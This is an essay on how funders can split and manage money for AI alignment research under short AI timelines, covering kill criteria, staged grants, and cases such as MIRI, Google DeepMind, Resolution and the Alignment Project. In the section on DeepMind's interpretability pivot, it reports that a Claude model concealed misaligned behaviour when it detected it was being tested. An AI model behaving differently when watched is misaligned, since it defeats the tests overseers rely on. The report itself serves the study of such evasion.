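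With plenty of time, the better review helps little and the worse one does harm. Stopping a good agenda loses 980 (its value of 1,000 minus the 20 saved) and stopping a bad one saves 20, so one wrongful stop cancels the savings from 49 correct ones. If reviewers pass 20 per cent of bad agendas, the review does more good than harm only if they wrongly stop fewer than about 31 per cent of good ones.

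An agenda that fails the better review still has a 1.9 per cent chance of success, so finishing it is worth about 19 and costs 20. An agenda that fails the worse review has a 3.2 per cent chance, so finishing it is worth about 32 and also costs 20. A funder with money to spare should therefore pay for the second stage even if an agenda fails the worse review.

Reviews are much more useful if money is scarce and there are plenty of agendas to fund. With a budget of 220 and no review, the funder can pay for both stages of 10 agendas and gain 280. With the better review, the same budget covers about 34 agendas and the gain is about 965. Even the worse review raises the gain to about 650. But if only 10 such agendas exist, the better review adds 5 to the 280, and the worse one subtracts 93.

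Short timelines strengthen the case for reviews, as the last two columns show. This is because they reduce what the funder loses by stopping a good agenda but not what it saves by stopping a bad one. With a 24 per cent chance of being in time, the agenda is worth starting only if the funder can stop it and the reviewers are fairly good.

These figures assume that the review does not change what researchers attempt. If fear of the review makes them choose safer ideas, and the chance of a breakthrough falls from 5 to 4 per cent, the gain from the better review drops from 28.5 to 21.6. A funder can reduce that fear by guaranteeing people's pay, but the guarantee also costs money.

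### What a promise not to stop costs

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, study this drawback for investors in new companies. Failure tolerance may encourage people to innovate, but investors who offer it fund less radical innovations. In *Innovation Policies*, they describe how an investor demands a share of the company in exchange for tolerance, and this share rises with how radical the innovation is. If the share is too high, the project cannot start. They find that competition can make this worse, because all investors may offer tolerance to attract founders, leaving no money for the most experimental projects.

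The staged example shows the same effect. A funder who promises to pay for both stages needs a 2.2 per cent chance of success to break even, while one who can use the better review needs only about 0.9 per cent. On an agenda with a 1 per cent chance, the first funder would lose 12 on average and the second would gain 0.9.

In the investors' case, a founder usually fails along with the company. A research funder can make a cheaper promise that covers the team but not the project. Suppose the funder pays the team an extra 3 whenever an agenda stops.

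| What the funder promises | Lowest chance of success worth funding |
|---|---|
| Nothing after the first stage | 0.9% |
| The team's pay if the project stops | 1.2% |
| Both stages of the project | 2.2% |

Guaranteeing the team's pay excludes far fewer radical projects than guaranteeing the project's funding does. This calculation also assumes the team produces nothing useful while on guaranteed pay. For an agenda with a 5 per cent chance of success, the pay guarantee is worth its cost if greater honesty lets reviewers reduce wrongful stops from 30 per cent to about 25 per cent.

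Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) point out that the option to abandon a project becomes more valuable as experiments become cheaper. If AI cut the cost of the first stage from 2 to 0.5, the lowest chance of success worth funding would fall by a quarter for a funder who can stop at the review, but by only 7 per cent for one who has promised to fund both stages. An alignment funder could therefore use cheaper research to start more agendas, provided it had not already promised the money to the first few.

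### Which agenda to try first

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a related problem that economists now call Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown prize and costs something to open, and the searcher can keep only one prize. Weitzman showed that the best strategy is to give each box a reservation price, which is the smallest guaranteed prize that would make the box not worth opening. The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once the best prize found is worth at least as much as the next box's reservation price.

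For a box that contains either a prize V or nothing, the reservation price is V − c ÷ P, where c is the cost of opening it and P is the chance of the prize. The agenda above, with both stages funded, has a reservation price of 1,000 − 22 ÷ 0.05, or 560. A quick project that costs 10 and has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 100 has a net value of 80, far more than the agenda's 28, but a reservation price of only about 89. The funder should therefore try the agenda first. If it succeeds, the funder saves the cost of the quick project, and if it fails, the quick project is still available.

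*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes an example of Weitzman's in which the box that should be opened second looks better on ordinary measures and is also cheaper and less risky. The advantage of the right order is sometimes small, though. In this report's example it is worth only 0.5, because the agenda has a 5 per cent chance of saving the funder 10.

A deadline changes the order in which the funder should try the projects. If the agenda has a 24 per cent chance of being in time, its overall chance of success is 1.2 per cent and its reservation price is below zero, so the funder should never start it. With the better review, the expected cost falls to 6.5 and the chance of success in time to 0.84 per cent. Because the funder can stop the agenda, its reservation price rises to about 226, and it is again worth trying before the quick project.

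Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher can wait for one result before opening the next box, and that one prize is enough. An alignment funder may not have time to wait, and developers may need several results together. But the funder should still follow the rule in one respect, by comparing an agenda with the other things the money could buy when deciding whether to stop it. The same disappointing result could then justify stopping in a year with many good proposals and continuing in a year with few.

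### Soft deadlines

A funder also has to consider that the team may exaggerate its progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, analyse a multistage project in which only the researcher can see whether an early stage has succeeded.

In the best contract, the funder guarantees money until a certain date. If the researcher reports progress by then, the funder sets a fairly short, firm deadline for finishing. If not, the funder puts the project on probation and ends it at random, with the same probability each day, unless the researcher reports progress first.

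With a simple cutoff, a team with nothing to show would be tempted to announce a breakthrough on the last day. Under Green and Taylor's contract, that false report would set a short deadline for the final stage, which a team without the breakthrough would probably miss. The probation also gives an honest team a reason to admit that it needs longer. If the funder ended 5 per cent of the projects on probation each month, a team would have a 54 per cent chance of surviving a year.

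A foundation would struggle to explain to a team that it had ended their project by lottery. Later work by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues considers a sponsor who cannot commit to random endings. That sponsor should commit more time and money to the project than one who can, even though the project is worth less to it. They also conclude that overruns and cancellations, which people usually regard as failures, are a necessary part of good project management.

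The theory team needs no such contract for its theorems, because a computer can check a proof. But the team could sincerely and wrongly report that it had found the right definition. A short deadline for using the definition to predict something would test that claim.

### Active management at ARPA-E

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy (ARPA-E) funds risky energy technology. Most public funders award grants and then intervene little. By contrast, *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E staff can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

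ARPA-E staff still seem willing to take risks. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tend to fund proposals on which experts disagree, and seem to prefer those that reviewers describe as creative. The projects chosen this way did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This fits the theory that a funder who can stop a project is freer to start a radical one, but it does not show that the power to stop caused the risk-taking. ARPA-E also gives its directors unusual freedom to choose projects and help run them. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes this freedom and active management as important to the agency, but notes that they do not guarantee success.

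An alignment funder could not copy the system exactly, because a manager can measure how much energy a new battery stores but not how much progress has been made towards a theory of generalisation. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the model suits research with a definite mission, on technologies at the start of an S-curve, where improvement is slow at first and then accelerates. Theoretical alignment research may not have reached even the start of the curve.

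ARPA-E's managers also rely on discretion. A manager who can end a project at any time can react to problems that nobody foresaw, but a theory team under that manager would never know which failures would end its project. For a protected bet, the funder and the team have to agree in advance on the conditions for stopping, and the funder has to give up the right to stop the project for any other reason except misconduct.

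### Terms for the theory grant

The agreement for the eight-year theory programme could look like this.

| When | What happens | What would count against the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant starts | The team names the hardest step and a way to test it | The team cannot name any result that would change its mind |
| After three serious attempts at a definition, or 30 months if sooner | Outsiders test whether the definition predicts how models behave | 12 or fewer correct predictions out of 20 |
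| Up to a year later | The team gets one extension to try a different approach, then repeats the test | 12 or fewer correct again |
| Every January | The funder averages several AI forecasts and compares them with the team's finishing date | Less than a 10% chance of being in time, two years running, with no useful smaller result in reach |

If the agenda ends, the funder states the ground in writing and pays the team for two more years.

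The hardest step comes first because an early failure saves the cost of the later steps. Suppose a project needs two steps that cost 5 each, a hard one with a 20 per cent chance of working and an easy one with a 90 per cent chance. A team that tries the hard step first expects to spend 6, since it will usually stop there. A team that tries the easy step first expects to spend 9.5 for the same overall chance of success. The easy step should come first if the hard one costs far more, so the general rule is to start with the step that has the lowest cost divided by its chance of failure.

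For the test, an outside group could train 20 pairs of small models. The theory team would receive the training data and methods, and predict which model in each pair will behave as intended in a new situation. Random guesses would be right for half the pairs on average. Suppose predictions from a good theory would be right for 75 per cent.

| Pass mark | Useless theories that pass | Good theories that fail | Net gain in the staged example |
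|---|---|---|---|
| 15 out of 20 | 2% | 38% | 27.8 |
| 13 out of 20 | 13% | 10% | 39.5 |

The stricter mark resembles the standard many sciences use for a statistically convincing result, but here it does slightly worse than no test, because good agendas are rare and stopping one loses a lot of value. If the extension gives every team a second, independent attempt at the lower mark, only about 1 per cent of good theories fail both times, while about a quarter of useless ones pass.

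A good theory might still not predict anything after 30 months. Leo Gao notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones. A theory team should likewise face a test that a promising but incomplete theory could pass. The test could be to predict the behaviour of small models, which is easier than predicting that of a frontier system. The team should agree beforehand that the test is fair.

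The outsiders should also try a simple alternative, such as predicting that the model with the better ordinary test score will behave better. If the theory can't beat this, developers have not yet learned anything new from it. The outsiders should choose the models after the team has fixed its definition, so that the team can't adjust the definition to suit the test. Google DeepMind imagines a similar case, in which a lie detector does well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie.

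Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses a similar system on a much shorter scale. It sets a time limit for open-ended exploration in advance, usually two weeks, and recommends discussing the results with someone outside the project. The team says researchers who want to continue without a concrete test of their findings should set a new limit, but only once. Otherwise, it warns, they can spend months on unproductive work.

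A commenter objected that the most important scientific work would fail this kind of review. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. This is a good objection to asking the theory team how developers will use its results. It is a weaker objection to a test of prediction, since Newton could have calculated a planet's orbit without knowing how anybody would use the result.

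The judges should include at least one person who doubts the agenda and one who understands it well enough to defend it. None of them should be competing for the same money. Each could estimate the chance of success instead of voting. The funder would then learn whether they think the agenda is hopeless or merely unlikely to work, which matters because a 2 per cent chance may be enough to continue.

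### Years or work done

AI makes it harder to choose a review date. Suppose the theory programme's eight years consist of five years of proofs and experiments, which AI can do five times as fast, and three years of choosing definitions, which still happens at the usual human pace. The programme then takes four years. A review at the end of year three, which would have come less than halfway through the original programme, now comes three-quarters of the way through.

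A funder could instead hold the review after a set amount of work, as in the draft terms. Google DeepMind's advice supports this, since the team says time limits should depend on how long experiments take, what they cost and how many people are involved. The team says developing new model designs, for example, needs longer limits because results arrive slowly.

The funder has to choose the right work to count. With AI help, a team could prove a hundred theorems in a month without learning whether its definition was any good. Serious attempts at the hardest step are a better measure, although somebody has to judge which attempts were serious. Counting money spent is simpler. If the review comes after a quarter of the budget is spent, a team that buys a lot of AI labour will reach it sooner. But the price of that labour is falling, so the same spending will pay for more work each year.

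The January check, which covers the other ground for stopping, still has to use dates, because transformative AI will not arrive later if the team falls behind. A date is also a useful backstop for the test, because a team that made no serious attempts would otherwise never face a review.

### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, and in 2017 it began new lines of research that relied more on engineering. In 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research.

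MIRI (2024) gave time as its main reason for the change. It thought the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and was pessimistic that technical work would have time to produce results unless governments slowed AI down. It also had a better alternative than before, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing hope, relatively speaking, for an international agreement to halt frontier development.

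But MIRI had already stopped one programme because of its results, more than three years before the announcement about policy. In December 2020, its then leader Nate Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor the founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

MIRI's forecasts in 2024 were not especially short by the standards of late 2026. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was nine years to AGI and the mean was 14.6. An eight-year programme starting then would have had roughly even odds of finishing before AGI. On that forecast, lack of time would rule out alignment research only if the research needed much longer than eight years, and MIRI did say that people's understanding of alignment was far below what they would probably need.

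Soares and Yudkowsky might not have resumed the work even with ten more years, because the obstacle for them was partly the difficulty of the problem. According to the same update, both believed that people should find ways to enhance human cognition before attempting technical alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers.

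MIRI's move shows how outsiders can mistake a decision about time for a judgment of the ideas. A commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. Outsiders who make this mistake may abandon work that could still be useful with a pause or with help from AI. A funder can reduce this risk by publishing its estimates of P and K separately.

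A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a technical AI governance team. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves. Governments have not agreed to the halt it wanted, though Christiano and Jurkovic have since called for a pause or slowdown.

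### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave two reasons for moving away from complete reverse-engineering in December 2025. It was disappointed by the results of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, and it thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to particularly value research that pays off in that period. But it said it would still want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. More time would therefore not have reversed the decision, so the evidence about the research mattered more than the timeline.

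The strongest evidence came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first measuring how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be for the technique to be useful. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls learning little in the first half of that year.

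The team then tried the technique on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoders would work better in unfamiliar situations, and this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team decided that sparse autoencoders did not justify as much work as the field was putting into them.

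A later case supported that decision, because sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple method. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model could often detect that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activity between two prompts and subtracted it. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time.

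This is close to a good use of a kill criterion, except that the team chose its tests only after months of work. The team also kept its researchers, who moved to new problems and found their skills useful there. They still describe full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving a personal view, disputed the evidence. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao also argued that knowing why a method works helps people tell when it will stop working, which matters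 if AGI looks very different from current models.

Commenters replying to Gao raised both grounds again. One said an agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, research can deserve support even when its present results look very limited. Another doubted that full understanding of a large model was possible, since no person could hold all its detail in mind.

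The evidence has since changed. Part of the field had turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, withdrew that interpretation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the famous examples were errors and that researchers can study neurons directly. Its preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent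 of neurons interpretable in an older model.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support the claim in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they find that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Neel Nanda publicly disagrees and thinks Cammarata stretches the meaning of "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Someone could also know what every neuron responds to without understanding how billions of them produce a decision.

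If Cammarata is right, the disappointing results of 2024 were evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against the goal of understanding networks. Google DeepMind had listed superposition among the obstacles that prevented complete reverse-engineering. A kill criterion should therefore specify whether a failed test ends one method or the whole agenda, which is why the extension in the draft terms requires a different approach.

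Even if Google DeepMind was wrong to give up the ambitious goal, the damage was limited because researchers at Goodfire, OpenAI and elsewhere kept working towards it. The theory programme might have no other funder and no other team working on it, so stopping it by mistake could end the whole line of research. Its funder should therefore require stronger evidence than a company needs to reassign one team in a crowded field.

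## How to divide the money

A funder can usually support both the theory programme and the testing projects. Because it funds the best quick projects first, a slow programme can be a better use of money than one more quick project, even if quick research is better on the whole. The right split depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls for each kind of research.

### The allocation rule

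A funder dividing money between quick and slow research can give each track a weight, w. The weight is the value of doubling the track's budget if time were unlimited, multiplied by the share of that value the funder can expect to keep given its AI timeline. If returns are logarithmic, one more dollar adds value proportional to w ÷ x, where x is the track's current budget.

In the best split, the last dollar is equally valuable on both tracks. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving it. So

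w(quick) ÷ x(quick) = w(slow) ÷ x(slow)

and each track's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight.

Suppose the quick and slow tracks would be equally promising with unlimited time, so that each would get half the money. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, the quick track's results, due by January 2029, have a 0.72 chance of being in time, and the slow track's, due by January 2033, have a 0.37 chance. If late results are worthless, each track's share is proportional to its chance, so the quick track gets 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.37), or 66 per cent, and the slow track gets 34 per cent.

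Programmes as slow as the theory programme, which has a 0.24 chance of finishing in time, would get 25 per cent of the money. Their share would rise to 36 per cent if their unfinished work kept 22 per cent of its value, as in the most optimistic handoff case.

If returns are instead constant, the thousandth dollar does as much good as the first. Each dollar then adds 0.72 on the quick track and 0.37 on the slow track, so the quick track should get everything. In an intermediate case, where a track needs four times the money to achieve twice as much, its value grows with the square root of spending, and the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights.

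| How value grows with spending | Quick track | Slow track |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 66% | 34% |
| With the square root | 79% | 21% |
| In proportion | 100% | 0% |

If returns are logarithmic, a funder that gets the split slightly wrong loses very little. The next table shows how large a cut in the total budget would do the same damage as each mistake, assuming the right share for slow research is 34 per cent.

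| Share given to slow research | Equivalent cut in the whole budget |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 34% |

A funder therefore doesn't need to know the in-time probabilities precisely, but it should be wary of cutting slow research to almost nothing. The harm from very small shares comes partly from the assumption of logarithmic returns, which makes the first few dollars on any track very valuable. The formula will assign money to the slow track even if that track has no good projects.

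### Which returns alignment funding has

The formula applies to everything spent on a track, including other people's money. Suppose the field has already spent $100 million on quick research and $10 million on slow research, and a new funder arrives with $50 million. With the same weights, the best division of the combined $160 million is about $106 million for quick research and $54 million for slow research. The new funder should give about $6 million to quick research and $44 million to slow research, even though the quick track has almost twice the weight.

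In this example, a funder with only $1 million should give all of it to slow research, because that is too little money to change the balance. A small funder's returns are close to constant, so it does best by finding the most underfunded good work and concentrating on it. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes an individual donor's similar approach, which focuses narrowly on projects that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence. The donor looks for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems.

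Across the field, returns to funding seem to diminish, but not immediately. The Alignment Project began in 2025 with about £15 million. When OpenAI added £5.6 million, it said the money would pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted and judged to be high quality. At that scale, money limited the fund more than the supply of good proposals did.

Coefficient Giving has far more money and the opposite problem. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they still had no good applications to fill many critical gaps. They had to close an open call for proposals so that staff could work on strategy and headhunting, and this work takes far more staff time per dollar granted. If each additional million takes more work to place well, returns are diminishing.

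Returns to the whole field's spending may diminish more slowly than a logarithm would imply. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how the chance that AGI goes well depends on how much money funders start with. With its inputs, $400 million gives a 9 per cent chance, $4 billion gives 32 per cent and $40 billion gives 67 per cent. The first tenfold increase adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 35, whereas under logarithmic returns they would add the same amount. This result comes from the assumption that success follows an S-shaped curve, on which early work achieves little until the field is well enough prepared. Cook and Corlouer chose the curve and its inputs by judgment.

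Slow research programmes also need a minimum amount of funding. If the eight-year theory programme costs $2 million a year, it needs $16 million. A funder with $30 million that follows the 34 per cent rule would set aside about $10 million, which covers only five years and might achieve very little. The funder should either pay for the whole programme and accept spending a larger share on slow research, find a partner, or leave slow research to others.

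Resolution's founders make a similar argument for a large organisation. They think small nonprofits struggle to afford the engineering that automated research needs. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research very successfully, which takes a lot of computing. If they are right, giving the money to one large organisation would produce more progress than splitting it among twenty theory groups.

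The logarithmic rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for a funder large enough to affect the whole field, as long as the funder rounds the slow share to an amount that pays for a whole number of viable programmes.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant of $160 million to Resolution is the clearest recent test of how a funder with short timelines can make a large, patient grant. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

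The Resolution grant is very large for this kind of work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. The grant is 13 times that amount.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to work on several approaches at once, including scalable oversight, theories of how neural networks learn, and game theory. Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed, and they accept that all their bets could fail. If six independent bets each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 47 per cent. Resolution's actual bets share managers, security and AI tools, so some failures would probably happen together.

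The conditions on the $52 million concern Resolution's capacity rather than its results. Resolution can lose the money by failing to hire, but not because a theorem turned out to be false. This fits Manso's advice, since a researcher can try an unfamiliar method and fail early without putting the second part of the grant at risk.

However, an organisation that gets more money when it has more staff has a reason to lower its hiring standards or to recruit people who are already doing good work elsewhere. Resolution's founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced researchers who could join founding teams, and that their own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

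Growth would also use up the money faster. The base grant comes to $2.7 million per person for 40 people, and the full grant comes to $2 million per person for 80. If each person cost $500,000 a year including computing, the full grant would last 80 people four years, or two years at $1 million each. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit norms and expects to use large amounts of computing, so the grant may support less patient work than its size suggests.

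Funders will probably judge Resolution's results when its money runs low. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown success with partly automated theory and experiments. Researchers who know this may choose work that will look successful by then, as they would under a formal review. The founders see a similar danger inside AI companies, where they think most safety research has narrowed to too few approaches because urgent work draws people in. To guard against this, they plan to give a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over research direction, culture and hiring.

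Coefficient Giving has in effect let Resolution make part of the decision about how to divide its money. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research, and the directors report to him. If one approach fails, they can move its people to another without applying for a new grant, which protects the people more than the projects. But unlike an outside funder, Resolution's leaders would be judging research areas they have worked on or hired staff for. Coefficient Giving could ask them to publish in advance what would persuade them to close each area.

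### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project divided its money very differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and 60 received grants in fields ranging from mathematics to economics. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

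| | Resolution grant | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $160 million | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Recipients | One organisation with several research areas | 60 projects |
| Usual size | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Length | No announced end date | 6 to 24 months recommended |
| What further payment depends on | Hiring and computing needs | Monthly milestone reports |

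The lengths and payment terms come from the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute normally paid researchers monthly, after they had done the work and reported on milestones. If a team could not finish its project, the funders could end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless the team had valid reasons. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended. The institute recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly.

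According to the same document, the selection board had no preference between immediate impact and longer-term, transformative effects, or between theory and experiment. But under the grant terms, an applicant with an eight-year agenda would have had to propose a piece of it that could reach milestones within two years. A funder that wants slow research has to change the length and conditions of its grants as well as its selection criteria.

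The scheme was good at finding new people. For example, it funded Stanford physicists to test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a trained model will do. Their work is close to the subject of the theory programme, and a short grant may be enough to find out whether the method works at a useful scale.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. On a later page, *The Alignment Project*, it says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that gets a promising result in 18 months may therefore have to persuade a new funder from the beginning.

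### A combined design

A funder can use the strengths of both approaches by paying for many small projects and a few bets with protected funding, and by deciding in advance how a small project can qualify for that protection.

Take a funder with $100 million. Averaging Kokotajlo, Ord and the expert panel gave in-time probabilities of about 0.87 for January 2029 and 0.51 for January 2037. If the tracks would otherwise be equally promising, the slow share is 37 per cent. Kokotajlo's forecast alone gives 25 per cent. The funder settles on about a third and divides the money like this:

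| Part of the budget | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects | $66 million | 22 grants of 18 months, at $2 million a year each |
| First protected bet | $16 million | One eight-year programme, starting now |
| Second protected bet | $16 million | An eight-year programme chosen from the small projects |
| Reserve | $2 million | Outside tests and expert reviews |

The small projects have kill criteria and come in several waves, so that earlier results can inform later projects. Some measure how well safety techniques work on current models. Others are the first 18 months of possible long-term agendas.

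The second protected bet shows why the funder needs a promotion rule. If a typical untested agenda has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the funder's review is as accurate as the better one in the staged-funding example, an agenda that passes has about a 16 per cent chance. The team does the first part of its programme during the trial, so the trial delays the research only if the team then has to wait months for a decision. The funder can avoid that by deciding before the small grant ends.

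The promotion rule should reward teams for learning something important. A team that showed its first definition was wrong, explained why, and used the explanation to find a better one should be able to win the eight-year grant. Promoting the teams with the best early results would reward early success, which in Manso's model makes researchers choose familiar methods. A team that wanted the grant would then pick a definition it already knew would pass the test.

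The funder should also ask whether the agenda needs a long grant. A team that could do its next step in another 18 months should get another small grant. Moving a team to a long grant makes sense when it has found a hard step that will probably take several years and its approach could succeed even if the other approaches the funder supports fail.

Small grants sometimes lead to larger projects. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a donor who funded five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious, so that the researcher did not have to spend that time applying for jobs. A year later the researcher founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare. The article advocates this kind of grant, so its examples are selected for success. Because there was no promotion rule, the researcher had to raise the larger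 sum from other funders.

Finally, the funder needs to say what would make it change the split. It could recalculate the slow share every January from the same set of forecasts, and change the split only if the result differs from the current share by more than 10 percentage points two years in a row. The change would apply only to money not yet promised.

Errors smaller than the 10-point gap do little harm. In the earlier table, giving slow research 25 per cent instead of 34 was as bad as losing 2 per cent of the budget. Stopping and restarting teams could easily cost more than that.

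A good deal of alarming news would not set off this trigger. Replacing Kokotajlo's January 2029 figure with 0.5, and reducing the 2037 figure in proportion, moves the slow share from about 37 to 38 per cent, because the news also lowers quick projects' chances of finishing in time. But if the average in-time probabilities became 0.8 for quick projects and 0.2 for slow ones, the slow share would fall to 20 per cent, more than 10 points below the funder's current third. If it were still that low a year later, the funder would start no more protected bets and would move the uncommitted $16 million to small projects.

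### How the design can fail

A protected programme can become permanent. After eight years the team will have staff, an office and friends at the foundation, and if the foundation is its only funder, refusing a renewal will mean closing it down. A funder that can afford two long programmes at a time and always renews both will never start a third, however good the new candidates are. The protection should therefore have an end date, after which the team competes with the best small projects on equal terms. The two years of guaranteed pay make it easier for a funder to refuse a renewal.

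Reopening the budget after every forecast causes the opposite problem. The rule that followed Jurkovic's median would have cut, restored and cut the same project within two years. Even if the funder never withdraws the money, a team that sees the split reviewed every few months will start to prepare for cancellation. Its best people may leave, and the others may choose work they can publish quickly. A foundation can make its promise more credible by transferring the money to a separate account that its staff cannot use for anything else.

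Protected money can also end up paying for quick work without anyone breaking a rule. If a new model behaves alarmingly and the theory team knows how to study it, six months on that problem can seem more useful than six months on definitions. One such detour may be right, but after four, the funder has paid for a slow programme and received a series of testing projects. The team could state in its annual report how much time it spent on its original question, so that any change of purpose is deliberate.

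The small projects can fail as a group if they are too similar. If each has to pass a test within 18 months, applicants will propose whatever is easiest to test, and 22 grants may explore only three or four ideas. The funder can check for overlap when it chooses each wave. It can also give a few grants to projects that reviewers disagree about, as ARPA-E's directors do.

### How fast to spend

A funder has to choose how much to spend this year as well as how to divide the money between tracks. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder holds all the money for AI risk. Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and whatever it keeps earns interest. Returns to spending diminish, and old research can become less relevant. The model calculates the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of AGI going well.

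The next table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030.

| Median AGI date | Alignment is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The two lower figures in the last column are rough, because Cook and Corlouer give 6 to 9 per cent for them elsewhere in the essay. All these rates are well above the 3 per cent or less that they estimated funders were spending in 2022.

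Harder alignment favors faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is far away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. With little time left, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve, but with more time it can save until it has enough money to get there. In the model, funders with more money should also spend a larger fraction of it each year.

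A funder with short timelines could conclude that nothing it does before 2030 will help, and save its money in case AGI comes later. Cook and Corlouer found that saving is only occasionally the best plan. For it to be best, success must, among other things, be unlikely at first but become much more likely after preparation that the field could complete within a few decades. Starting the theory programme now also prepares for late AGI, but by spending money instead of saving it.

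High spending rates are hard to combine with long grants. A fund that spends 30 per cent of its remaining capital each year, with no growth or new donations, has about 8 per cent of the original left at the start of year eight. The theory programme's most expensive years would come just as the fund was running out. The funder should therefore set aside the money for all eight years at the start and count it as spent.

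The model treats all research as one stock, so it cannot be used to divide money between quick and slow projects. Cook and Corlouer also say that it deals poorly with research other people would do anyway. It also assumes that a funder can always turn money into research at a smoothly rising price, an assumption that matters a great deal at the end of 2026.

### The money from AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing in November could make far more money available. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

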